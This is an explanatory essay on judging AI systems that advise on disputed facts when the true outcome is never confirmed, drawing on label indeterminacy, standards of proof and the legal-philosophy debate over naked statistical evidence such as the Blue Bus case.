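# Judging AI fact-finding when the truth is never confirmed

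## Which questions never get a confirmed answer?

Fact-finding is the part of settling a dispute in which someone decides what happened. The fact-finder is a judge or jury in court, and an arbitrator or official elsewhere. AI systems now advise on the same questions, such as who was responsible for an accident or whether a claim was honest. Insurers no longer treat the technology as an experiment, according to Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026). Developers normally test an AI system by comparing its outputs with the true answers, called the ground truth. They can't do this for many disputes because nobody ever learns the true answer.

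In an invented insurance claim, a woman comes home to find a back window open and her bedroom drawers on the floor. She reports a camera, a laptop and an inherited gold bracelet missing. She has no receipt or photograph for the bracelet, and the police close the file without an arrest. The insurer's AI system marks the claim as fraudulent, and the insurer refuses to pay. She writes one angry letter and gives up. Her file now carries the word "fraud," and nobody will ever find out whether that is true. In machine learning, that word is a label, which is the answer people record for a case and then use to train or score an AI system, whether or not it is true.

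### Why the answer never comes

Her claim raises several questions, and they resist an answer for different reasons.

Whether the bracelet was in the drawer is a matter of fact, and the only problem is that no record of it survives. Few claims come with footage, but Santiago (2026), in *Frankenmuth proves fraud on camera, still loses half the case*, reports on one that did. The claimant swore that he needed a cane, and surveillance then caught him driving and shopping. A Michigan appeals court still reversed half of the insurer's win.

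Now suppose that her policy required her to set the burglar alarm, and she forgot. Would the burglar have gone elsewhere if the alarm had been on? This question is counterfactual, meaning it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Even a perfect recording could not answer it, because it would show only the evening that took place. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) gives a much graver example. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient and the patient dies, no later discovery can show whether the patient would have woken up. Disputes over whether a chemical caused one person's illness also raise a counterfactual question.

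In other cases, the decision itself determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this problem and illustrated it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Because earlier decisions determine which cases get a label, or known outcome, the labeled cases are not a random sample of all cases. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive examination. Insurance fraud is similar, since investigators mostly look into claims that someone already finds suspicious, and the insurer learns next to nothing about the claims it pays without question.

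In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes advising a small-loans company as a graduate student. The company wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers' decisions. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the company could use repayment data to see which decision was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment data, so the company couldn't tell whether the system was too generous.

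Selective labels and counterfactual questions overlap, since what a jailed defendant would have done on bail is a counterfactual too. But selective labels leave more to test against, because some defendants are released, and their conduct supplies labels for cases at least somewhat like the hidden ones. A lender could even approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, though a similar experiment with life support would be unethical. No such experiment would reveal what an alarm would have done on a particular evening in the past.

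The last reason is that people can disagree about how a rule applies even when they know all the facts. Suppose the woman had left the back window on the latch, and the policy covers only owners who take "reasonable care." Two people who agree on every detail of that evening could still disagree about whether she took reasonable care. Legal theorists have long argued over whether such questions have a right answer, a dispute that Steging and Zbiegień (2025) summarize in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*. The legal realists, and later the critical legal scholars, held that legal rules often fail to yield a single answer. Ronald Dworkin replied that even a hard case has one, which proper interpretation can in principle discover. Dennis Patterson argues that truth in law depends on the accepted forms of legal argument, which makes it closer to institutional endorsement than to a match with outside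 facts. Even if Dworkin is right, someone testing an AI system has no independent list of the right answers to check it against.

These questions all differ from ones whose answers are merely late or expensive. A tester who wants to know whether a borrower will repay a five-year loan can wait five years. Forensic accountants may need months to establish whether a company's accounts conceal a theft, but a tester can pay them to investigate a random sample of cases and score the AI system on that sample. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists the properties that make a task easy to train AI on. It counts agreement about what a good solution is separately from the speed of checking one, and a task can have that agreement even if checking is slow.

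It is not always clear whether a question can get a confirmed answer. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) had language models triage insurance claims and found no ready-made answer key to score their choices against. He could have asked experts to write one, but that would have been costly, and the key would have depended on which experts he asked. Past a certain point, spending more money adds opinions without getting closer to the answer.

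### Label indeterminacy

Schoeffer and his co-authors introduced the term "label indeterminacy" for the problem this creates for people who build and test AI systems. They define it as a situation where at least some ground-truth labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them involves unverifiable assumptions or arbitrary choices, so nobody can make a principled selection among the estimates. Both parts of the definition are needed. If there were one well-founded way to estimate an unknowable label, not knowing it would do little harm. Having to choose among estimates would also matter little if more evidence could eventually settle the choice, as it can when a label is unknown only because no one has looked yet.

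Courts often leave questions without a confirmed answer. If the parties settle, nobody learns what the judge would have decided, and if the loser accepts a judgment, nobody learns whether it would have survived an appeal. Steging and Zbiegień, who tested ways of filling in the missing outcomes on human rights cases, distinguish this problem from ordinary selection bias. A developer who leaves out the settled cases gets a skewed sample, because parties do not settle at random, but one who includes them has to record an outcome that no one knows.

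Schoeffer and colleagues measured how much the choice can matter, using the records of 2,676 patients treated after cardiac arrest at one American medical center. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of these patients, whose chances of recovery will therefore stay unknown. The researchers built ten prediction models that differed in how they handled those 1,650 patients. One model ignored them, another assumed that the doctors had always been right, and several used estimates from a panel of specialists.

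The ten models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes. All ten had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93. AUC, the usual score for such models, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random patient who did not. On patients with unknown outcomes, the models' predictions differed widely. Clinicians often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold in deciding whether to continue treatment. At that threshold, one model's predictions would have supported withdrawing life support for 52% of these patients, and another's for 0.6%. For 323 of them, about one in five, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%.

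When two predictions about a patient conflict, at most one can be right, and the score that testers normally rely on did not help identify which. Accuracy is the share of findings that match the truth, so it cannot be measured where the truth is unknown.

Calibration asks less of any single prediction, but measuring it still requires confirmed answers. A system is calibrated if the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out true 80% of the time. Imagine that an AI system gives 100 insurance claims an 80% probability of fraud. Investigators resolve 40 of them and confirm fraud in 32, so the system looks perfectly calibrated on the resolved claims. The other 60 stay open, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the resolved ones. The true fraud rate among the 100 could be anywhere from 32%, if all the open claims are honest, to 92%, if all are fraudulent. Shen, Huang and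 colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about cardiac arrest in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. They find that calibration against outcomes is undefined for the patients for whom the exact probability matters most. They have experts' estimates for those patients, but they treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as ground truth.

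Selective labels leave a tester somewhat better off, because the tester can sometimes calculate how large the uncertainty is. D'Amour describes a result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that does this. Suppose the AI system would have approved some applicants whom loan officers refused, and these people make up 10% of all applicants. If all of them would have repaid, the officers were wrong about that 10% and the system was right. If all of them would have defaulted, the reverse is true. So the difference between the two error rates could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, and data from those officers alone cannot narrow it without further assumptions. The range shrinks as the system agrees with more of the officers' refusals. A system that agrees with all of them is easy to evaluate but not much use to a lender that wants to reach new borrowers.

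### Two ways for a verdict to be correct

So far "correct" has meant true to what happened. Lawyers also call a verdict correct when it is right on the evidence under the legal standard, and a verdict can be correct in one sense but not the other. Suppose that the bracelet was real, but its owner had made two similar claims in three years and described the bracelet differently each time someone asked. A careful fact-finder might properly conclude that she was lying, which would be right on the evidence but false. Someone who decided her case by tossing a coin might reach the truth, but that wouldn't make it a good method. Helzner makes the same point about decisions in general: "A good outcome is not the same as a good decision." How a decision turns out depends partly on luck.

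Courts have to make a definite finding even when they are in doubt. Lord Hoffmann explained how in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. He said that a fact either happened or it did not, and that the law uses only the values 0 and 1: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the tribunal is still in doubt, the side with the burden of proof loses. Verdicts used as data for AI therefore don't record the doubt. A finding that barely passed gets the same label as one that no reasonable person would question.

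### Standards of proof and the odds

Whether a finding is right on the evidence depends on the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before a fact-finder may find against someone. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described the standard as a way to instruct fact-finders on how much confidence society thinks they should have in their conclusions. American law has three common standards.

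The usual standard of proof in civil cases is preponderance of the evidence, which many writers read as a probability above 50%. It lets the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion," according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), quoting an earlier case. The Court applies it even to securities fraud. A more demanding standard, clear and convincing evidence, applies where a statute or the Constitution requires it, for instance before a state ends a parent's rights over a child, and in a few other cases of unusual government coercion, such as taking away someone's citizenship. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts have refused to put a number on that, but scholars often assume 90% or 95% for the sake of argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*. Writers disagree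 about whether any of these standards is really a probability.

If standards of proof are probabilities, the law has several because each balances two kinds of error differently. A wrongful finding holds someone liable or guilty who is not, and a missed finding fails to hold someone who is. A stricter standard produces fewer wrongful findings but more missed ones. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan worked out which threshold minimizes the expected harm from error. Call the probability of guilt P, the harm of a wrongful finding W and the harm of a missed finding M. The fact-finder should find against the accused when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × W, or equivalently when P is greater than W / (W + M). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful finding is nine times as bad, it is 90%, and at nineteen times as bad it is 95%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy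 notes that the threshold should then vary with the stakes of each case, which is awkward because the law fixes one standard for a whole category of cases.

To reach any such probability, a fact-finder must start with the base rate, which is how common something is in a group before anyone considers the evidence in the case. The likelihood ratio then measures what the evidence adds. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert, the culprit left type A blood at the scene, and the accused has type A blood, as does half of the suspect population. The blood at the scene was certain to be type A if the accused is guilty, but had a one-half chance of being type A if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 to 1, so the evidence doubles the odds of guilt, whatever they were before.

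Very strong evidence can still leave a fact-finder undecided when the base rate is low. Suppose that one insurance claim in a hundred is fraudulent, and that an AI system flags 99% of fraudulent claims and only 1% of honest ones. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of 99. The arithmetic for a flagged claim is then:

prior odds of 1 to 99 × likelihood ratio of 99 = even odds

Counting claims gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 claims, the system flags 99 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. A flag alone therefore establishes only a 50% probability of fraud, which just fails the preponderance standard because that standard requires more than 50%.

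The obvious source for each figure in that calculation is past claims whose truth somebody established. If the real base rate were one in twenty, the same flag would mean an 84% probability of fraud, compared with about 9% if the rate were one in a thousand. An insurer that seldom finds out which of its claims were fraudulent has no direct way to tell which rate applies.

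## Why does a high probability alone seem too little for a verdict?

Suppose the insurer improves its system until a flagged claim has an 80% probability of being fraudulent. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold under Kaplan's formula is 50%, so the insurer should win. If a wrongful finding of fraud is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, so the insurer should lose.

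This approach to standards of proof belongs to legal probabilism, a research program that applies probability theory to evidence and verdicts. It remains a minority view among legal scholars, according to *Legal Probabilism* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most of its supporters treat P as the degree of belief that the evidence justifies, since the event either happened or didn't.

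The formula contains only P and the two harms, so it makes no difference where P came from. It could come from case-specific evidence, which is about this person or event, such as a witness report. It could also come from bare statistical evidence (many writers call it "naked statistical evidence"), which gives only the frequency of something in a group to which the person or event belongs. Under the formula, if both kinds lead to 80%, both should lead to the same verdict, but most people who have written about the subject feel that they shouldn't.

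### Three cases and three witnesses

Krauss (2020), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, reprints the three most often cited cases. In the simplest form of the Blue Bus case, a bus injures someone at night and nobody can identify it. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 20%. The victim sues the Blue Bus Company. In 100 such accidents, a court would be wrong about 20 times if it always held Blue Bus liable and about 80 times if it never did. Most scholars nevertheless think the victim should lose if she has no other evidence.

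In a second version of the case, the evidence is a bystander's testimony instead of traffic figures. The two companies run equal numbers of buses, and the bystander, who gets the color right 80% of the time, testifies that the bus was blue. The prior odds are 1 to 1 and the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the odds that the bus was blue are 4 to 1. The probability is 80% again, but this time the evidence seems good enough for a verdict.

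The Blue Bus case is based on a real one that involved no percentages. At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, a woman was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to the right and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair." She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. Its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour trip via Main Street, so that bus should have been on the road when she crashed. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company without letting the jury decide.

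Justice Spalding of the state's highest court upheld that ruling in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). A private or chartered bus could have used the street, he wrote, and it was not enough that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" the plaintiff. Proof by a preponderance of the evidence required "actual belief" by the tribunal. He used an example from an earlier case, that knowing most new cars are colored doesn't entitle anyone to find that a particular undescribed new car is not black.

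The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen supplied the second case. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who climbed the fence. They sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, so he loses under the threshold view. Cohen thought this result manifestly unjust. The same evidence would also defeat every other spectator. Krauss points out that if admission cost a dollar, the organizers could bring a thousand separate suits and collect $1,000, although the gatecrashers owe them only $501. One remedy he considers is to let them collect about fifty cents from each spectator.

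Cohen's numbers don't suit a comparison with a witness, because nobody would rely on a steward who was right 501 times in 1,000, which is little better than a coin toss. The comparison works better with higher numbers. The legal scholars David Enoch and Talia Fisher imagine a stadium in which 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers. It still seems odd to make John pay just because he was sitting there. But if a steward testified that he saw John climb the fence, most people would think that was enough, even if such reports were wrong one time in ten.

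The third case, from the legal scholar Charles Nesson, is a criminal one. A distant witness sees 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard with a guard. One prisoner walks away and hides in a shed, and the other 24 kill the guard. The hidden man then rejoins the group, and nobody can tell which one he was. Each prisoner therefore has a 96% probability of being guilty, which is above both the 91% threshold and the 95% that scholars sometimes assume for reasonable doubt. Few people would convict any of them on that basis.

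Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, compares this case with a conviction that rests on an eyewitness. The eyewitness may be at least as likely to be wrong, but that risk is less obvious because no one can calculate it as precisely. Shaviro doubts that this difference could support a strong moral distinction, though he concedes that the intuition is persistent enough to need closer study.

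### What mock jurors do

Scholars built these cases to provoke a reaction, so their own reactions are weak evidence of what other people think. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells gave versions of the Blue Bus case to people acting as jurors. In his story a bus kills a dog belonging to Mrs. Prob, who is color-blind and can't say which of two companies operated the bus. One group learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. Another group heard from an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away, who had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident. A second witness testified that the attendant's log was wrong 20% of the time.

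Both groups put the probability that the Blue Bus Company was responsible at about 80% on average. But only 8.2% of the people who saw the traffic figures held the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those who heard about the log. A misunderstanding of the probabilities can't explain the gap, since the two groups agreed about them.

Wells also tried two versions with tire tracks. In one, an official testified that the tracks matched 80% of the Blue Bus Company's buses and 20% of its rival's. In the other, the official had used a matching technique that was right 80% of the time, and said he believed a particular blue bus had hit the dog. Participants again put the probability at about 80% in both versions, but they tended to hold the company liable only in the second. This complicates the usual description of the effect as a dislike of bare statistics. The tracks were evidence about this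 accident because they came from the bus that killed the dog, yet participants still tended to find them insufficient when the official reported them as percentages of two fleets.

Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, replicated Wells's result and tested whether people prefer to rely on another person's belief. They found no such preference, since participants accepted a computer program's conclusion about the bus as readily as a human witness's. Participants more often found for the company when they could easily imagine the rival's bus hitting the dog, but this explained only part of the effect.

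*The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) is a small replication at Ohio State University. It is useful because Tripp first checked that participants knew the legal standard. She told 152 students that preponderance means more than 50% and then quizzed them on it. She excluded 38 who failed the quiz and another 22 who made more than one mistake in a later recall test, leaving 92. Some had to remember two colors while they decided, and others had to remember seven, which was meant to leave less attention for careful reasoning. The table gives the results for the 80% versions beside Wells's.

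| Experiment and evidence | Average estimate that the company was responsible | Held the company liable |
|---|---|---|
| Wells, share of traffic | about 80% | 8.2% |
| Wells, attendant's log | about 80% | 67.1% |
| Tripp, tire tracks, two colors | 78% | 29% |
| Tripp, attendant's log, two colors | 67% | 46% |
| Tripp, tire tracks, seven colors | 76% | 46% |
| Tripp, attendant's log, seven colors | 71% | 73% |

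Students who read about the tire tracks thought the company was more likely to be responsible than students who read about the log did, but they held it liable less often. Each of Tripp's groups had only about a dozen people, so the individual comparisons in the table are not statistically significant. The overall difference was significant, with 44% holding the company liable based on the log and 24% based on the tracks. These figures include versions in which the evidence pointed to the company with only 40% probability.

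Even in Wells's log group, a third of participants ruled for the company. Across Tripp's 80% versions, 47% held the company liable, although every participant had just passed a quiz on what preponderance means. Mock jurors evidently don't apply a 50% threshold to witness evidence either, though they come closer to doing so.

Putting a number in the jury instructions does not seem to solve the problem. In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) tested whether describing the standard as 51% led to more correct verdicts. Sixty-seven law students received a mock civil case in which the probability of liability was 70%, 51% or 50.01%. McKinlay summarizes the result in the subtitle: "probabilistic evidence still defies correct liability assignment." The number also introduces a small inconsistency, because liability at 50.01% is more likely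 than not but falls short of 51%.

None of this establishes whether the jurors were right or wrong, because the experiments only describe a tendency. Krauss observes that psychologists call neglecting base rates a fallacy, but that he could find nobody who speaks of a "Wells fallacy."

### What courts do with statistics

Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, deny that American law generally shares the mock jurors' reluctance, though much of the literature assumes it does. They argue that courts reject unreliable evidence, and that some older opinions disparaged "probability" when the evidence was merely bad. In *Smith*, they note, the relevant pool was everything on the road that looked like a bus. Nobody had counted those vehicles, so the court never had an 80% probability to reject. Allen and Smiciklas searched for cases that treat probability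 itself as inadequate and found none. In 2014 the Massachusetts court that decided *Smith* held that fingerprint evidence was enough to identify a culprit beyond a reasonable doubt, while acknowledging that such evidence is "necessarily probabilistic."

Courts have sometimes let plain frequencies support a conviction. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a jury to infer that a defendant's heroin had been smuggled into the country, because the vast majority of heroin in the country had been. In mail fraud cases, prosecutors must prove that someone used the mail, and federal courts have accepted an office's usual practice as proof. One appeals court upheld a conviction even though the witness conceded that the office might not have followed its practice every time.

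These cases count as verdicts on statistics alone under the definition in Ross's *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, which requires only that one essential element of the case has nothing but statistics to support it. But the frequencies here established where the heroin came from or how a letter traveled, while in the Blue Bus and prison yard cases they have to establish who did it.

DNA evidence comes closer to supporting a verdict on probability alone. In a "cold hit", police match DNA from a crime scene to a stored profile of someone they had no other reason to suspect. *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (Ross, 2021) cites several convictions that courts have upheld with no other evidence of identity. In one, *Wilson v. DPP* (2017), an expert told an Irish court that the chance of an unrelated person having the same profile was one in a billion.

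That figure is not the probability that the defendant is innocent. Suppose that, before the match was known, five million people were equally likely to have left the sample. The prior odds that the defendant left it were then about 1 to 5 million. A likelihood ratio of a thousand million raises those odds to 200 to 1, a probability of about 99.5%. A close relative with a similar profile, or a laboratory mistake, would lower that probability.

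Two English cases are consistent with the threshold view, though they seem to contradict it. In *R v. Lashley* (2000), five or six people in the United Kingdom might have had the profile, so the match alone made the defendant at most about 20% likely to be the source. In *R v. Watters* (2000), the prosecution had not ruled out the defendant's brother, and the judges added that the lack of other evidence was not in itself a reason to allow the appeal.

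Writers disagree about whether a DNA match is the same kind of evidence as the bus company's share of the traffic in the Blue Bus case. Some distinguish them because the culprit left the sample at the scene, while the company's share of the traffic existed before the accident. Allen and Smiciklas think this distinction is unhelpful. They reply that somebody certainly left the sample, but the inference that it was the defendant depends on how common the profile is in the population.

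Civil courts have occasionally been willing to accept statistics as proof. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.*, which Ross describes as very similar to the Blue Bus case, the judges were willing to base liability on the share of vehicles that one company owned. But in an older railway case, *Virginia & S.W. Ry. Co. v. Hawk*, the court was hostile to statistics. Ross reads neither decision as a general rule. American courts also accept statistics in employment discrimination suits, and in some suits over generic drugs where nobody can tell which manufacturer made the pill. When workers at a Tyson Foods plant sued over unpaid time spent putting on protective gear, the U.S. Supreme Court let them rely on average dressing times. According to Krauss, civil courts tend to accept statistics when individual proof would be impossible to get and injured people would otherwise go without a remedy.

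Krauss argues from this practice that statistics should be able to suffice in general. He starts from a presumption that all relevant evidence should be given due weight, and he complains that writers worry about fairness to defendants while overlooking the plaintiffs and crime victims who lose when courts discount good evidence. Philosophers have offered many accounts of what bare statistics lack, such as the power to give a fact-finder knowledge. Krauss is willing to grant that statistics lack these things, but he objects that no one has shown why a verdict needs them.

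Ross takes the more limited position that bare statistics are sometimes enough. Suppose women committed 99.9% of game console thefts, and only one man and one woman could have stolen a particular console. Ross would not convict the woman, because repeated use of such figures would oppress a whole group. He also thinks the prison yard differs from a DNA case, since convicting every prisoner would mean knowingly convicting one innocent man.

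Ross adds a legal distinction that philosophers often blur. Evidence is admissible if the fact-finder may hear it, and sufficient if it is enough to let the case go to the fact-finder. Whether it meets the standard of proof is a later question. A prosecutor may show that a murder suspect owns kitchen knives, but a judge would throw out a case that consisted of nothing else. The plaintiff in *Smith* lost at the sufficiency stage. Ross suggests that critics of bare statistics would do best to argue that statistics alone are never sufficient. A rule that made them inadmissible would exclude DNA evidence even where other evidence supported it.

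A judge's view of the matter can be found in Niall (2025), in *Lessons in Mathematics*, an address by the Chief Justice of the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia. Niall accepts that the civil standard means a probability above 50%, but he denies that judges reach it by calculation. They must feel "actual persuasion," a phrase from a 1938 Australian case that closely resembles Spalding's "actual belief." He discusses three trials in which appeal courts later objected to the prosecution's figures:

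- In *People v. Collins* (1968), the prosecutor multiplied invented frequencies for beards, ponytails and yellow cars to get odds of 1 in 12 million.
- A doctor testified against Sally Clark, an English solicitor accused of killing her two sons, that the chance of two natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one such death, as though the deaths of two brothers were independent.
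- In *Ward v. The Queen* (2018), a telephone company's witness put the probability that a phone was in a certain area at 95%, but could not explain consistently where the number came from.

All three fit Allen and Smiciklas's account because the figures were bad. Niall agrees that better mathematics is the answer to poor mathematics, and he describes DNA evidence as powerful and accepted.

His deeper objection applies even to good figures. He says liability based on population data might be defensible but would "lack the normative force that the rule of law requires." He also argues that putting a number on reasonable doubt would mean openly tolerating a certain percentage of wrongful convictions. Like the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe, he fears that trial by mathematics would dehumanize the process, and he extends that fear to algorithms. The argument about reasonable doubt is weak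 as it stands, since any standard short of certainty will convict some innocent people whether or not anyone states the number. And requiring "actual persuasion" doesn't explain why a judge may be persuaded by a DNA match but not by a company's share of the traffic.

Niall's best example of the danger comes from medicine. After the conviction of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, statisticians developed a system to monitor death rates among doctors' patients. A pilot picked out a doctor whose rate was even higher than Shipman's. Investigators found that he worked in a seaside town with many retirement homes and conscientiously helped dying patients stay out of the hospital.

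## What might standards of proof track besides probability?

A bus company's share of the traffic and a fallible witness can make the same claim equally probable, but only the witness seems to justify a verdict. Many philosophers think this reaction is correct, and they look for a property that only the finding based on the witness has. Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, thinks the puzzle calls for a standard that requires more than probability but less than certainty. He gives the Blue Bus Company 90% of the traffic and doubts that anyone would trust a passing eyewitness that much. If he is right, a court that accepts the witness and rejects the figures is choosing a greater risk of error, and it needs some other benefit to justify that choice.

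### Evidence that depends on the fact

In 1986 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that evidence must have an appropriate causal connection to the claim. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, explains that the claimed event can cause the evidence, as when a burglary leaves fingerprints, or the evidence can be of something that caused the event, as when a gambling debt leads to a theft. The two can also share a cause, as when a man's rage leads him to abuse a police officer and, later that evening, to attack a pedestrian. A witness's report of a blue bus can pass this test because a blue bus can cause the report. The Blue Bus Company's share of the traffic fails because the accident did not cause it.

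Some statistics do have causal connections, though. In an example Gardiner takes from the philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann, Oppy walks past a music venue, sees people going in without paying and joins them. Eighty people attend, and only ten have paid. The other gatecrashers helped to cause Oppy's gatecrashing, but the figures still don't seem enough to convict him. A defender of Thomson can reply that the crowd influenced Oppy by tempting him, whereas a court would use the figures to calculate the odds against him. The reply is fair, but it means that causation isn't enough, because the causal connection also has to be what makes the evidence persuasive.

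Thomson's test also has a problem with innocent defendants. An innocent man has no guilt that could have caused the evidence against him, so none of that evidence could pass the test. Yet honest witnesses sometimes identify the wrong person, and a court that believes them on good grounds has met its standard of proof. Thomson answers that a civil court only needs to think it more likely than not that it has facts guaranteeing liability, and it can be wrong about that. Gardiner finds "guarantee" an odd word for a standard as low as the civil one.

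Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, replace the causal connection with a counterfactual. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. A finding, likewise, is sensitive if the fact-finder would most probably not have made it had it been false. (Statisticians use "sensitivity" for something else, the share of true cases that a test detects.)

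The idea comes from a lottery puzzle. You hold one ticket in a million, the draw has taken place, and you haven't heard the result. You almost certainly lost, but most people would say you don't know it. Now suppose your chance was one in a thousand and the newspaper has printed someone else's numbers. Allowing for misprints, the probability that you won is again one in a million, but this time you do seem to know you lost. If you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers, and you would have believed it. In the first case, you would still have believed you had lost even if you had won, because the odds would have been the same.

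The bus cases work the same way. If a red bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have held the Blue Bus Company liable. A court relying on the company's share of the traffic would still have held it liable, because that share would have been the same. Enoch and his co-authors think sensitivity also explains why courts accept DNA evidence, since the defendant's profile would almost certainly not have matched the sample if he had not left it.

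Sensitivity can't replace probability. Suppose that 95% of the buses in town are red, and that a bystander who is right 80% of the time reports a blue one. Her report is sensitive, because she would probably have said "red" if the bus had been red. But the prior odds that it was blue are 1 to 19, and her report multiplies them by 4, so the probability that it was blue is only about 17%. Courts would have to require both sensitivity and a high enough probability.

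Sensitivity also doesn't match people's reactions very well. In Wells's tire-track experiment, a bus from the rival company would have had an 80% chance of leaving different tracks, so a finding based on the tracks is as sensitive as one based on a witness who is right 80% of the time. Mock jurors still tended to reject the finding based on tracks. Conversely, Gardiner notes that plenty of ordinary evidence is insensitive. A man's fingerprints may be in the victim's house because he knew her, and would be there whether or not he killed her. Enoch and colleagues reply that good individual evidence is sensitive, while even good traffic figures are insensitive.

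As Gardiner points out, a false finding can't be sensitive, because the fact-finder made it even though it was false. If the law required sensitivity, every wrongful verdict would break the rules of proof, however strong the evidence had been. One way to avoid this is to assess the kind of evidence instead of the particular finding, for example by asking how often a witness like this one says "blue" when the bus is red. That rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and testers can sometimes measure it.

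Enoch and his co-authors raise the most damaging objection themselves. They ask readers to choose the legal system under which their children will live. System A convicts only on sensitive evidence, or only when the court knows that the accused is guilty. System B doesn't, but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They think choosing A would be "epistemological fetishism" and doubt that sensitivity has any legal value of its own. They defend sensitivity only because people have a reason to obey the law when verdicts depend on what they did. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they returned to the charge of fetishism and described their 2012 explanation as only a beginning. Krauss objects to the philosophers' accounts in general on similar grounds.

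The choice between A and B is easy partly because the reader knows which system is more accurate. Courts that never learn the truth can't compare their error rates. A parent who didn't know the error rates would have some reason to prefer courts whose findings at least respond to the facts. Sensitivity might therefore be a useful sign of accuracy where nobody can measure accuracy directly, though this doesn't make it valuable in itself.

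### Errors that the evidence leaves open

A finding is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, whereas sensitivity requires that the court would not have made the finding if the claim were false. A finding can be safe without being sensitive, as the mail fraud cases show. If an office almost never departs from its usual practice, a finding that it mailed a letter could not easily have been wrong. But the finding isn't sensitive, because the evidence of usual practice would be the same if a clerk had delivered this one letter by hand.

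The philosopher Duncan Pritchard judges how easily an error could have happened by how much would have had to be different for it to occur. A verdict based on traffic figures is unsafe, however large the Blue Bus Company's share, because very little would have had to change for the bus to be red. He suggests that the witness would be wrong only if someone had done something like paint a red bus blue to make trouble for a rival. The legal scholar Michael Pardo also argues that safety, not sensitivity, should matter in law. Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* that they doubt the value of safety too.

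Pritchard's example makes the witness seem more reliable than she is, since people can misread a bus's color even when nobody has repainted it. In *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes*, Fratantonio imagines a witness, Hally, who is prone to color hallucinations, though neither she nor the court knows it. Her report could easily have been wrong, so the plaintiff should lose under Pritchard's test, even though nobody in the courtroom has any reason to doubt her. Pritchard could reply that the test should depend on how remote an error seems. Fratantonio answers with a second case, in which a judge who has just seen a film with an Italian villain can't help suspecting a witness named Mario of perjury, so an error seems close only because the judge is prejudiced.

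Smith's own proposal is normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. Suppose a red bus turns out to have caused the accident. This needs no explanation given the traffic figures, since one bus in ten was red. But if a witness said the bus was blue, her false testimony needs an explanation, such as that she lied, hallucinated or misremembered.

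Fratantonio objects that these failures are the ones that make up a witness's known error rate. Someone who knows that witnesses are wrong 30% of the time, and why, shouldn't be surprised by another mistake. Smith could answer that a general account of why witnesses fail doesn't explain why this one failed, and I think most people who learned of her mistake would still ask why. The two cases do differ in this way, but the difference would matter more to someone investigating a mistake than to the defendant, because the mistake harms the defendant just as much either way.

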